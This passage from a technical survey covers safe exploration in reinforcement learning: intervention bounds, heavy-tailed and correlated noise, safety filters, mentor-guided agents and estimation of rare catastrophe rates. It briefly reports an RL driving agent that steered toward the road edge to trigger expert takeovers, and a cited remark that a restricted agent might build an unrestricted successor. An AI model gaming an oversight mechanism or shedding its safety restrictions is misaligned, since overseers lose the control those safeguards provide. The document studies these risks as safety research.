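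ε/(1 − γ) × (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ))

where K is the largest range of actions that the rule accepts in any state. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 12,000ε, compared with 100ε if the expert always drove. To keep the bound below 1%, the expert must fail less than once in about 1.2 million steps. The distribution of the agent's exploration noise does not appear in the bound. It affects only the probability that the rule rejects the agent's action.

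In a driving simulator, the agent had almost no accidents during training, and the expert intervened less often as the agent learned. Training with weaker experts led to more accidents. Peng and colleagues also had to penalise interventions. Without the penalty, the agent learned to steer towards the edge of the road so that the expert would take over, and it never completed a route by itself.

### Heavy-tailed and correlated disturbances

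The table compares the quantity that each theorem limits with its assumptions about noise.

| Method | Quantity limited | Noise in the environment or measurements | Exploration noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murali and colleagues | Probability of any unsafe step in the run | Sub-Gaussian measurement errors, no disturbances | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Every step must be safe | None | Must keep every possible next state in the zone |
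| Wendl and colleagues | Expected discounted cost per episode | Independent Gaussian disturbances | Any, if the check comes after the draw |
| Vignola and colleagues | Expected total cost per episode | Independent Gaussian disturbances | None |
| Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Failure probability after each policy update | Covered only through the critic's estimates | Sets which actions are available for resampling |
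| Peng and colleagues | Expected discounted number of failures | Included in the expert's failure rate | Sets how often the expert takes over |

Heavy-tailed or correlated measurement errors can make a safety estimate too confident. In the Mars example, the confidence interval after 100 measurements allows for an average error of 5.2 standard errors. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, their average exceeds this about once in 5 million cases. If they instead follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and the same variance, it does so about once in 3,000, usually because of one very large error. Cauchy errors are worse, because the average of 100 of them is as widely spread as a single one.

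Correlated errors are even more damaging than the Student-t errors. If the rover's tilt sensor has Gaussian errors that keep 0.9 of their previous value, and the rover takes all 100 measurements in a row, the average falls outside the allowance about 21% of the time because the measurements largely repeat the same error. The theorem excludes this case because it requires each error to have a mean of zero given all the earlier ones.

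Heavy-tailed noise is easier to handle when its distribution is known. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) addresses how to tune a controller without testing unsafe settings. The method simulates many measurement errors and uses the largest as a bound on the real error. For 99% confidence that the bound fails at most 1% of the time, the first test of a single quantity needs 508 simulated errors. The largest is typically 3.2 standard deviations for a Gaussian and 6.7 for the Student-t, so the Student-t confidence interval is about twice as wide and exploration is more cautious. For a standard Cauchy distribution, the largest is typically about 470. The designer must simulate the errors realistically, and the method draws them independently.

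Correlated disturbances can also make the fallback less safe than expected. Suppose the fallback needs ten steps to stop a gripper 1 cm from a wall, and disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm push the gripper at each step. If the disturbances are independent, the probability that their total exceeds 1 cm towards the wall after ten steps is 0.08%. If each disturbance retains 0.9 of the previous one, and the latest was two standard deviations towards the wall, the probability is 61%. Leon and Kara's result implies that the algorithm would have to track the disturbance as well as the system's state.

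With heavy-tailed disturbances, a single push can carry the gripper into the wall whatever the fallback does. SOOPER's argument about switching could still hold if its cost estimate accounted for such pushes, but the fallback would have to stay within the budget despite them, which might not be possible near a wall.

### How exploration noise affects a filtered robot

A sound safety filter stops dangerous exploration noise before it reaches the motors, but the structure of the noise still affects how often the fallback acts. Suppose the gripper is working 0.3 cm from a wall with a noise scale of 0.1 cm, and the filter rejects every push that would reach the wall. The table shows how often the filter rejects a push, and how long the agent can explore if the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode after the first rejection.

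| Exploration noise | Proposals rejected | Average steps until the first rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian | 0.13% | 740 |
| Autoregressive Gaussian, φ = 0.9 | 0.13% | More than 1,300 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom, variance 1 | 0.69% | 140 |
| Cauchy | 10% | 10 |

With Cauchy noise, the agent would explore for only about ten steps before the fallback took over, so the filter would keep the gripper away from the wall but also end most of the exploration. The autoregressive noise allows longer exploration than independent Gaussian noise because its large draws come in clusters and only the first in each episode triggers the fallback. If the filter returned control after each intervention, about 45% of rejections would be followed immediately by another.

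Frequent interventions would do little harm if the fallback always worked. Otherwise,

expected catastrophes = number of interventions × probability that an intervention fails

In *SafeExplorer*, 8.7% of the recovery interventions for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant ended in a fall. At that rate, noise that triggered twice as many interventions would cause about twice as many falls. Compared with ordinary PPO, the method still reduced falls during training 43-fold for Ant, 21-fold for a model of the four-legged Unitree Go1 and 255-fold for a two-legged runner. These comparisons assume that a recovery controller is already available.

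A filter may also fail to correct a poor policy in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) trained a controller for a drifting car. At first, the filter changed the planned path heavily, but the car still strayed so far off course that episodes ended early. Later in training, the agent proposed smoother paths and the filter intervened less.

The filter protects against exploration noise only if the designer adds the noise to the agent's proposed actions, before the check. Noise added afterwards reaches the motors unchecked and can also disturb the fallback's actions.

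## Exploring for ever without a catastrophe

A limit on the risk at each step can keep the total risk of catastrophe low in a run of known length, but not in one that never ends. If every step has at least a fixed probability p of catastrophe, whatever happened before, the probability of surviving N steps is at most (1 − p)^N, which approaches zero as N grows. A limit of 1 in 100 million per step keeps the total risk over a million steps below 1%. At that risk per step, an arm would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 million steps and a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a billion.

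An agent that explores for ever has to keep making its exploration safer. Suppose the steps are independent and step t has a probability pₜ of catastrophe, always below 1. The agent has a positive probability of surviving for ever exactly when S, the sum of all the pₜ, is finite. Because 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), the probability of survival is at most e^(−S), so catastrophe is certain if S is infinite. If S is finite, the probabilities after some step add up to less than ½, so the agent has at least an even chance of surviving everything after that step. It also has a positive chance of surviving the finite number of steps up to that point. The argument rests on the two Borel-Cantelli lemmas, for which *On the Borel-Cantelli Lemmas, the Erdős-Rényi Theorem, and the Kochen-Stone Theorem* (Arthan and Oliva, 2020) gives explicit rates.

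If the risk is 1/t from the second step onwards, the probability of surviving N steps is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × …, which equals 1/N. If the risk is 1/t², the probability is (N + 1)/(2N), which never falls below ½. After a million steps, the first arm has a one in a million chance of being intact, and the second has a chance of just over 50%.

A finite sum of per-step risks makes survival possible but not necessarily likely. The designer can improve the odds by starting further along the schedule. Starting a 1/t² schedule at t = 101, for example, raises the probability of surviving for ever to 100/101, or about 99%.

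### How fast the noise has to shrink

Suppose the arm stays at a fixed distance from a wall and hits it whenever a single push σ(t)ε is larger than u. For Gaussian noise, the probability that |ε| exceeds a large x is about √(2/π)·e^(−x²/2)/x. If the designer sets

σ(t) = u/√(2c log t)

then x is √(2c log t), and the risk at step t is about

t^(−c)/√(πc log t)

where log is the natural logarithm. The sum is finite if c is above 1. At c = 1 it is still infinite, though it grows extremely slowly.

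For a heavy tail with index α, the probability of exceeding x is about Kx^(−α), where K is a constant. To bring the risk down to Kt^(−c), the noise has to shrink as

σ(t) = u·t^(−c/α)

again with c above 1. The table gives the permitted scale in centimetres for u = 5 cm and c = 1.1.

| Noise | Step 1,000 | Step 1 million | Step 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.3 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.40 | 0.032 | 0.0025 |
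| Cauchy | 0.0025 | 0.0000013 | 0.0000000006 |

Gaussian noise can stay large enough to be useful almost indefinitely. The Cauchy noise has a scale of 13 nanometres at a million steps, which is too small a movement for any robot arm to execute, so exploration has effectively stopped long before then.

These schedules keep the sum finite, but making the total risk low requires a larger c or a later start. With c = 2 and starting at step 101 of the schedule, Gaussian noise falls from 1.2 cm to 0.67 cm over a million steps, and its total risk over an endless run is below 0.2%. Student-t noise on the corresponding schedule falls from 0.23 cm to 0.0005 cm and still has a total risk of about 2%.

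Pavlyukevich (2006), in *Cooling Down Lévy Flights*, finds the same threshold for a system with a restoring force. A particle moves in a landscape of several valleys under α-stable noise whose scale shrinks as (t₀ + t)^(−κ). If κ is below 1/α, the particle keeps jumping between valleys for ever. If κ is above 1/α, it may never leave its starting valley, and the probability that it ever leaves is of order t₀^(−(ακ−1)). For α = 1.5 and κ = 1, starting 100 times further along the schedule makes an escape ten times less likely. Getting trapped is a failure in the search for the lowest valley that Pavlyukevich was studying, but it is the desired result for an arm that has to stay in its safe region.

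Without a controller to pull the arm back, small pushes add up and the logarithmic schedule is no longer enough. A freely drifting gripper can stay between two walls for ever only if the sum of σ(t)² is finite. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise then has to shrink roughly as t^(−c/2). For c = 1.1, it is 0.0025 cm at a million steps, compared with 0.91 cm under the logarithmic schedule.

### How correlation alters the argument

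When the steps depend on each other, the total risk is still at most the sum of the risks of the steps, but a finite sum of 1 or more no longer guarantees any chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ever. Suppose a hidden fault will destroy the arm at a random step, with probability 1/(t(t + 1)) for step t. These probabilities add up to 1, so the arm is certain to break.

Correlation can also save an arm whose probabilities have an infinite sum. If the algorithm draws ε once and keeps it for ever at a constant scale, the arm either hits the wall on the first step or never does. Noise whose memory fades does not offer this protection. The inequality behind the Kochen-Stone theorem, which Arthan and Oliva also analyse, states that the probability of at least one exceedance is no less than

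S²/Σᵢₖ P(exceedances at both i and k)

For autoregressive Gaussian noise, the denominator is at most S² + CS, where C = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The probability of no exceedance is therefore at most C/(S + C), which goes to zero as S grows. For φ = 0.9, C is 19, so this probability is at most 16% when the expected number of exceedances is 100, and at most 0.2% when it is 10,000. Clustering can postpone the first exceedance, but it doesn't change the condition c > 1.

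Correlation has a larger effect on how far the arm moves. With the 10% controller, the gripper's position varies 2.3 times as much as the noise when the noise is white, and 7.1 times as much when φ = 0.9. The designer has to divide the Gaussian schedule by these factors to keep the position, rather than a single push, within 5 cm. At a million steps, this permits about 0.40 cm of white noise or 0.13 cm of the correlated noise.

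### Agents that have to try everything

The sum that determines survival also determines how much the agent learns. If the agent tries a useful action independently with probability 1/t² at each step t, it will try that action only a finite number of times and may never learn its value. It is certain to keep testing every action only if the sum is infinite for each one, and some of those actions may be fatal.

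Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, formalize this conflict as a theorem. They study asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent's expected future reward approaches the best still attainable from its current situation. This requirement is weak, because an agent stuck in a trap meets it once no action could do any better.

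The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings the agent close to the maximum reward for ever. Under this assumption, any event, including the agent's destruction, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer bring about its own destruction, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it became unable to destroy itself.

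The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose the agent tries some plan only finitely many times, although it keeps meeting the situation in which it could. Another environment could look identical so far but give the maximum reward for ever after one more attempt. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well there too, so it must make the attempt. The same reasoning applies after every further attempt, so it tries the plan infinitely often.
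2. If destruction remains accessible, some plan destroys the agent with at least a fixed probability. Trying that plan infinitely often makes destruction certain, like any fixed risk per step.

Simple random exploration may not even achieve the optimality that creates this danger. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent exploring with probability 1/t can miss features of the environment that appear at ever longer intervals. If an opportunity appears only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent's chances of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so it tests the opportunity only a few times. Slower decay doesn't solve the problem, because opportunities could be rarer still.

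AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In a simplified example, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 until an unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives 0 for ever. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to the second action never giving a reward. After an unsuccessful attempt at step 100, this probability rises to 102/103, and with a discount factor of 0.9 another attempt is worth at most 0.46, less than the certain ½. The agent therefore stops trying the second action. This is reasonable if attempts can be fatal, but it means the agent may miss the better action for ever.

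The theorem gives no time bound for the destruction, so it does not show that an asymptotically optimal agent would be dangerous within a million steps. It also depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible.

### Removing the premise

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reduces the difficulty to a choice between two untested actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. The agent has no information about which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The paper groups possible solutions into assuming that errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help.

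If every state can be reached from every other, no mistake is permanent and the agent can safely try everything. Resetting the agent after each episode has a similar effect. Cohen and colleagues object that researchers who assume mistakes are reversible may develop exploration strategies that fail disastrously in the real world. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) supports this objection with experiments that gradually made a hazard harder to escape. As the hazard became irreversible, every reset-free and safe-learning method tested ended up trapped, including those with learned recovery policies, while learners with resets remained stable.

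Prior knowledge, such as a fallback policy known to be safe, lets the agent rule out some environments before it acts. The agent then no longer has to test an action merely because it might lead to a huge reward.

With outside help, the agent can learn about a dangerous action without trying it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They prove that the probability of handing over control goes to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. In a 10 × 10 grid where a fifth of the cells held permanent traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it handed over control in about 7% of steps. The guarantee covers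 only exploration, so Mentee could still destroy itself while following its own policy.

### Asking a mentor when catastrophe is possible

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure safety over the whole run. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor for help. Its payoff, which it never sees, is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of surviving the run. Regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's.

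To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume that if the agent uses the mentor's action for one input on another input at distance d, the probability of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most Ld, where L is a constant.

Even with this assumption, an algorithm that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1, so the agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into f equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is correct. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and has a probability L/(2f) of catastrophe in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the agent can't infer the correct action in one section from the correct action in the next. If f is much larger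 than the number of questions, the agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, no single mistake has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 mistakes, so its chance of surviving is only about 1 in 77,000. With a million sections instead, each mistake would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe, and the agent would have about an 88% chance of surviving. The proof therefore needs f to grow faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of steps.

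The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity by the VC dimension or the Littlestone dimension, which limit how many different patterns of correct actions the class can produce. With a finite VC dimension, the inputs must also not be too concentrated in any small region. Their algorithm combines two rules:

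- It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random steps, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answers. It usually acts on a policy drawn according to these weights.
- If the mentor has never chosen the proposed action for a sufficiently similar input, it asks instead of acting.

The first rule limits the number of mistakes and the second limits the harm from each. With n-dimensional inputs and a run of T steps, the number of mistakes grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+1)), while the risk from each shrinks as T^(−2/(2n+1)). Multiplying the two gives a total regret of about T^(−1/(2n+1)), which goes to zero. The share of steps on which the agent asks a question also goes to zero, as T^(−1/(4n+2)).

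If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one-dimensional inputs would make about 100 mistakes in a million steps, with a regret of 1%, and would ask questions in 10% of steps. With ten dimensions, its regret would be 52% and it would ask in 72% of steps. A robot arm's observations usually have more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee provides little assurance for an arm unless its observations can be reduced to a few relevant quantities.

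The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a fixed one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe at each step will almost certainly have caused one after 10 million steps. The agent's regret would then be close to zero even if the agent had caused a catastrophe too.

### Extending the result to irreversible dynamics

In the 2024 model, the agent only has to avoid catastrophe. The 2025 paper adds rewards and lets the agent's actions determine which states it reaches, with no resets and infinitely many states. It defines regret as the difference in total reward between the mentor and the agent when both start from the same state. An agent that falls into a trap on its first step therefore keeps accumulating regret for the rest of the run, whereas it would count as successful under asymptotic optimality.

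Plaut and colleagues first show that an algorithm that normally sees every correct answer can also work when it sees them only at random steps. They then add the rule about asking in unfamiliar states, which makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, they split the regret into two parts, one from ending up in worse states than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions in those states. An algorithm that can avoid catastrophe in every environment covered by the assumptions keeps both parts small. If its total regret in the catastrophe problem is R, its loss of reward is at most (T + 1)R, so the average loss per step goes to zero when R does.

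The total loss and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Over a million steps, the agent would ask a question in about 3% of steps with one-dimensional states and 53% with ten-dimensional ones, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The algorithm also needs to know the policy class, observe the full state and have a perfect measure of how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues say it is not ready for practical use.

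### Exploration without end, led by mentors

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to general environments and lets the agent explore for ever. At each step t, the agent starts a period of exploration with probability t^(−1/3), and these probabilities have an infinite sum. Trusted mentors choose all the actions during these periods, so exploration causes no catastrophe if the mentors never cause one.

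The rest of the time, the agent maximises expected reward. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a very bad reward of −L possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it sees much more to lose than to gain from trying something new. When its expected future reward falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if L is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the shortest program that can recognise the event.

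The mentors' share of control approaches zero slowly. Each period of exploration lasts log t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the mentors would still be in control about 70% of the time around step one million and 26% around step one billion. The agent also cannot be computed exactly, and it avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without these restrictions.

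### Learning without a mentor

An agent without a mentor needs some other safe option. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025), the agent can either do nothing, for a reward of zero, or follow an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. The possible loss from acting grows at most in proportion to how far the situation is from familiar ones.

Heavy tails are dangerous here too, but in the distribution of situations the agent meets, not in its action noise. If the situations' distances from familiar ones follow a distribution with an infinite mean, such as the Cauchy, an agent that always acts on its first step can have an infinite expected loss from that step alone. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region, and only where the evidence so far does not show that acting is harmful. For any fixed distribution of situations, its average regret per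 step goes to zero. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from familiar and that distance grows with the planned length of the run, because the agent cannot find out whether acting is safe without risking an enormous loss.

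## Estimating the rate of events too rare to observe

Mathematical bounds hold only if their assumptions do, so a designer assessing the danger of a particular noise also has to measure how often it causes harm. This is difficult when catastrophes are rare, because most experiments won't contain any.

### What a test without catastrophes shows

Suppose that each of N independent episodes has the same probability p of a catastrophe. The probability that none occurs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the rate, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* states as

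1 − 0.05^(1/N)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large N the limit is close to 3/N. This is the rule of three, which *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes as the standard way to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug trial. An arm that completes 1,000 episodes without hitting the wall could still have a true rate of about 3 hits per 1,000 episodes.

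The limit is much weaker for whole training runs. Even if none of López and Cruz's 30 runs for a given noise schedule and task had contained a catastrophe, the risk per run could have been as high as 9.5%.

Self-driving cars have the same problem on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate that they reliably avoid injuries and deaths.

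### Comparing two kinds of noise

A comparison needs far more data than a single upper limit. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a formula in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* gives the number of episodes for each kind of noise as

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a rate of 1 in a million from 2 in a million takes about 23.5 million episodes for each noise. With five-second episodes, one robot arm would need nearly four years per noise, and the whole experiment would cause about 70 catastrophes. Telling 1 in a million from 100 in a million would take only about 80,000 episodes per noise. Catastrophe rates under heavy-tailed and light-tailed noise can differ by much more than a hundredfold when the motors don't limit the action, so the effects of tails should often be easier to detect than those of noise colour.

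The formula assumes that catastrophes occur independently, but training runs differ by more than chance would explain. At the highest noise level in *SafeExplorer*, the standard deviation of the number of falls per run was slightly larger than the average. A more general version of the formula allows for this variation. If the relative spread stays the same, detecting a doubling in falls takes about 39 training runs for each type of noise, even though every run contains many falls.

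### Counting clusters instead of steps

Steps within a run are not independent trials when the noise is correlated. Buriticá and colleagues give the probability of no exceedance in N steps as approximately e^(−θNp), where θ is the extremal index, the reciprocal of the average cluster size. Setting this to 5% gives the corrected upper limit

3/(θN)

After a million steps without an exceedance, the upper limit on the rate is 3 exceedances per million steps if the noise is independent, and 30 per million if exceedances come in clusters of ten on average. This correction matters when each exceedance adds to the wear on the arm. If the first exceedance destroys the arm, the relevant rate is that of clusters, θp, and its upper limit is still 3/N.

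When exceedances occur, the designer can divide the run into blocks of equal length and count each block with at least one exceedance as a single cluster. Suppose a run has 20 exceedances in four blocks. Treating the exceedances as independent gives a 95% interval of 12 to 31 for the expected number in such a run. The interval for four clusters is 1.1 to 10.2, and multiplying by the average cluster size of five gives 5 to 51 exceedances. The uncertainty is larger than this interval shows, because the calculation treats every cluster as having the same size.

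The blocks have to be longer than the time over which the noise is correlated. Episodes are suitable blocks only if the noise starts afresh in each one. If an algorithm generates pink noise 10,000 values at a time and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, ten consecutive episodes share the same slow drift.

A run without exceedances has no clusters to measure, so the designer has to estimate θ by simulating the noise or by using a lower threshold. For autoregressive Gaussian noise, clusters are larger at lower thresholds, so the second method gives a wider interval than necessary.

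### Extrapolating from near misses

An arm comes close to the wall more often than it hits it, and extreme value theory uses these near misses to estimate the probability of a collision. Lebedev (2020), in *Extremal Indices in the Series Scheme and their Applications*, gives the theory's central result that, after rescaling, the distribution of the largest of many independent values can approach only three types. These types correspond broadly to light tails, power-law tails and tails with an upper limit. Clustering doesn't change the type if the extremal index θ is above zero.

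The usual method records the closest approach to the wall in each episode and fits a curve to the values beyond a chosen line. The probability that a value goes more than y past the line is approximately

(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. A positive ξ gives a power law with tail index 1/ξ, a negative ξ gives an upper limit, and at ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/s).

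Suppose the gripper comes within 2 cm of the wall in 1% of episodes, and in those episodes it goes 0.2 cm past the 2 cm line on average. The estimated collision rate depends heavily on ξ:

| ξ | Tail | Collisions per million episodes |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | Ends 1.2 cm past the line | 0 |
| 0 | Exponential | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | Power law with α = 5 | 19 |

In 10,000 episodes there would be about 100 near misses, enough to estimate ξ only to within about ±0.2, so the same data could support all three estimates.

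More data don't help if something changes the tail between the near misses and the catastrophe. There are several ways this can happen:

- **Clipping.** Suppose the noise is Cauchy with a scale of 1 cm, and the motors can move the gripper at most 2 cm per step. A fit to the shorter movements would predict movements of more than 5 cm in 13% of steps, although the motors can't produce any.
- **A physical stop.** If a rubber buffer holds the gripper 1 cm from the wall, the recorded positions pile up there and the fitted tail ends at the buffer. The estimated risk is zero, even if a fast enough impact would break the buffer.
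- **A limit to recovery.** Suppose a balancing robot leans more than 5° in 1% of episodes, and each further degree makes a lean e times rarer. Extrapolating to 45° gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. If the motors can't recover from a lean of more than 15°, the robot actually falls about once in 2 million episodes.
- **A change of policy.** Near misses from early training describe a policy that the agent no longer uses.

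### Importance sampling

In a simulator, the designer can replace the noise with one that causes more collisions and then correct for the replacement. This is importance sampling. Every run that ends in a collision receives the weight

w = (probability density of its noise under the original distribution) ÷ (density under the replacement)

and safe runs count as zero. The average over all runs is an unbiased estimate of the collision probability, provided the replacement can produce every collision that the original noise can. For correlated noise, the densities have to take earlier draws into account.

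A gripper that moves 0.1ε cm per step under white noise has about a 3 in 10 million chance of ending more than 5 cm to the right after 100 steps. Ordinary simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate this chance with a standard error of 10%. Adding 0.5 to every draw makes half the runs end beyond that point. Each of these runs has a weight of at most 4 in a million, and about 570 runs in total give the same accuracy.

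If there is also a wall 5 cm to the left, the shifted noise almost never reaches it, so the estimate leaves out half the risk. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports the same problem in a simulated pendulum under random torque. A simpler method that used the same replacement distribution in every state found falls in only one direction and underestimated the failure rate by 54% on average.

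The paper's own method trains a neural network to choose the replacement distribution for each state. The network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning. The true failure rate was 1.96 in 100,000. With 50,000 simulations, the method's average error in estimating this rate was 6%, compared with 81% for ordinary simulation.

The replacement also has to suit the tail of the noise. A small shift in every draw works well for Gaussian noise, but for heavy-tailed noise the replacement should make single large draws more common. Replacing Student-t noise with shifted Gaussian noise would give rare runs such large weights that the estimate would have infinite variance.

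Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, restrict the replacement distribution to prevent infinite variance, but warn that finite variance doesn't guarantee a stable estimate from a limited number of samples. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights by sampling from a mixture of distributions. If a tenth of the runs use the original noise, for example, no weight can exceed 10. A kind of failure that the other runs miss would still be very hard to find, because only that tenth could reveal it.

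### Searching for failures

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues combined importance sampling with a search for dangerous situations. They trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and after about 300,000 training episodes it fell in about one episode in 110,000. That was too few falls to learn what caused them, so they trained a failure predictor on data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent.

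One way to find a failure is to draw many starting positions, run the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat until the agent falls. This search took about 33 episodes on average. The failure rate can be estimated by sampling starting positions in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. This method needed 15,000 episodes for a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true rate, compared with 510,000 for ordinary random sampling.

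The method depends on weak and strong agents failing in similar ways, and it changes only the starting positions, not the noise. But where the agent explored by adding randomness, the predictor received the amount of randomness as an input. A designer comparing types of noise could add the noise's colour and tail index as further inputs.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare events that arise from an agent's own random choices, as accidents from exploration noise do. The agents are language models, which sample each word from a distribution. The method adjusts a copy of the model to make the event more likely, limits how far the copy departs from the original, and weights the copy's samples to correct the estimate. For events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million,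 128 samples from the adjusted copy typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true value 95% of the time. Ordinary sampling needs about 100 billion outputs to estimate a probability of 1 in a billion with a 10% error.

Most of these events were appearances of particular words, chosen because their true probabilities could be calculated independently. Yang, Mittal and colleagues warn that the weights can be stable even when the samples miss some of the ways the event could happen.

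Finding a failure doesn't show how common it is. Delecki and colleagues note that methods that search for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe. Such a search is also a poor way to compare noise colours, because white and autoregressive Gaussian noise can both produce any finite sequence of pushes, including a fatal one, and differ only in how likely each sequence is.

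### A rate that changes during training

The policy keeps changing during training, so there is no single catastrophe rate to estimate. Suppose an arm has a 1 in 1,000 risk per episode for its first 1,000 episodes and a 1 in 1,000,000 risk for the next 99,000. The expected number of catastrophes is about 1.1, of which 1.0 comes from the first 1,000 episodes. Anyone who tested only the final policy and multiplied its rate by 100,000 episodes would predict 0.1.

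As a policy improves, its failures become rarer and harder to study. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "curse of rarity". At 3.6 failures per 10,000 attempts, collecting 100 failures takes about 280,000 attempts. The paper's method uses past outcomes to predict which scenarios are risky and collects more training data from those. The predictions rank scenarios by risk but are not calibrated probabilities, so they can't be used directly as failure rates.

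A designer can save copies of the policy throughout training and estimate each copy's catastrophe rate with its exploration noise switched on. Multiplying each rate by the number of episodes the copy represents, then adding the results, gives the expected number of catastrophes during training. The designer needs to save copies more often early on, when the rate changes fastest. Random testing may not distinguish between the later copies. When Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of the humanoid from different points in training, 36 never fell, so the researchers could not rank those 36.

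Saved policies also help separate two effects of noise. Red noise may cause more falls than white noise because it pushes the robot harder or because training with it produces a worse policy. Running the same saved policy with both noises isolates the first effect, and running policies trained with different noises under the same test noise isolates the second.

### An experiment to compare noise types

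A direct test of how noise structure affects catastrophes could use four colours (white, β = 0.5, pink and red) and two tail shapes (Gaussian and Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom), in all eight combinations. It would run in simulation as follows:

1. Generate Gaussian noise of each colour. For the heavy-tailed versions, replace each value with the Student-t value of the same rank, then rescale to a variance of 1. This replacement alters the correlation slightly, so adjust the original noise until the final spectra match.
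2. Use an algorithm with a fixed noise scale, such as TD3 but not SAC, to keep the effect of scale separate from those of colour and tail. Record the variance of the executed actions too, because clipping can make it differ between noises.
3. Train on tasks that respond differently to slow and fast pushes, such as a velocity-controlled arm beside a wall, a balancing robot and a load that swings from a cable.
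4. Test the policy regularly with the noise off, and stop when it reaches a set level of skill, such as 90% success in several successive tests. Set a maximum number of steps, and report the runs that never reach this level separately.

A further condition should pass heavy-tailed draws through an autoregressive filter, which produces longer bursts than the value-by-value replacement.

For every run, the researchers would record the following up to the stopping point:

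- exceedances of several noise levels, counted both as steps and as clusters
- contacts with the boundary, including their force and duration
- jerk, calculated from the robot's motion as well as its commands
- total harm, with costs for wear, impacts and broken parts set in advance
- the time of the first catastrophe, if there was one

Stopping each run at a set level of skill would account for the benefit of noise that speeds up learning, since shorter runs leave less time for catastrophes. The simulator would replace a broken arm and continue, so the researchers could count later catastrophes too. They should also report the share of runs that reach the required skill before the first catastrophe, since that catastrophe would end a real arm's training.

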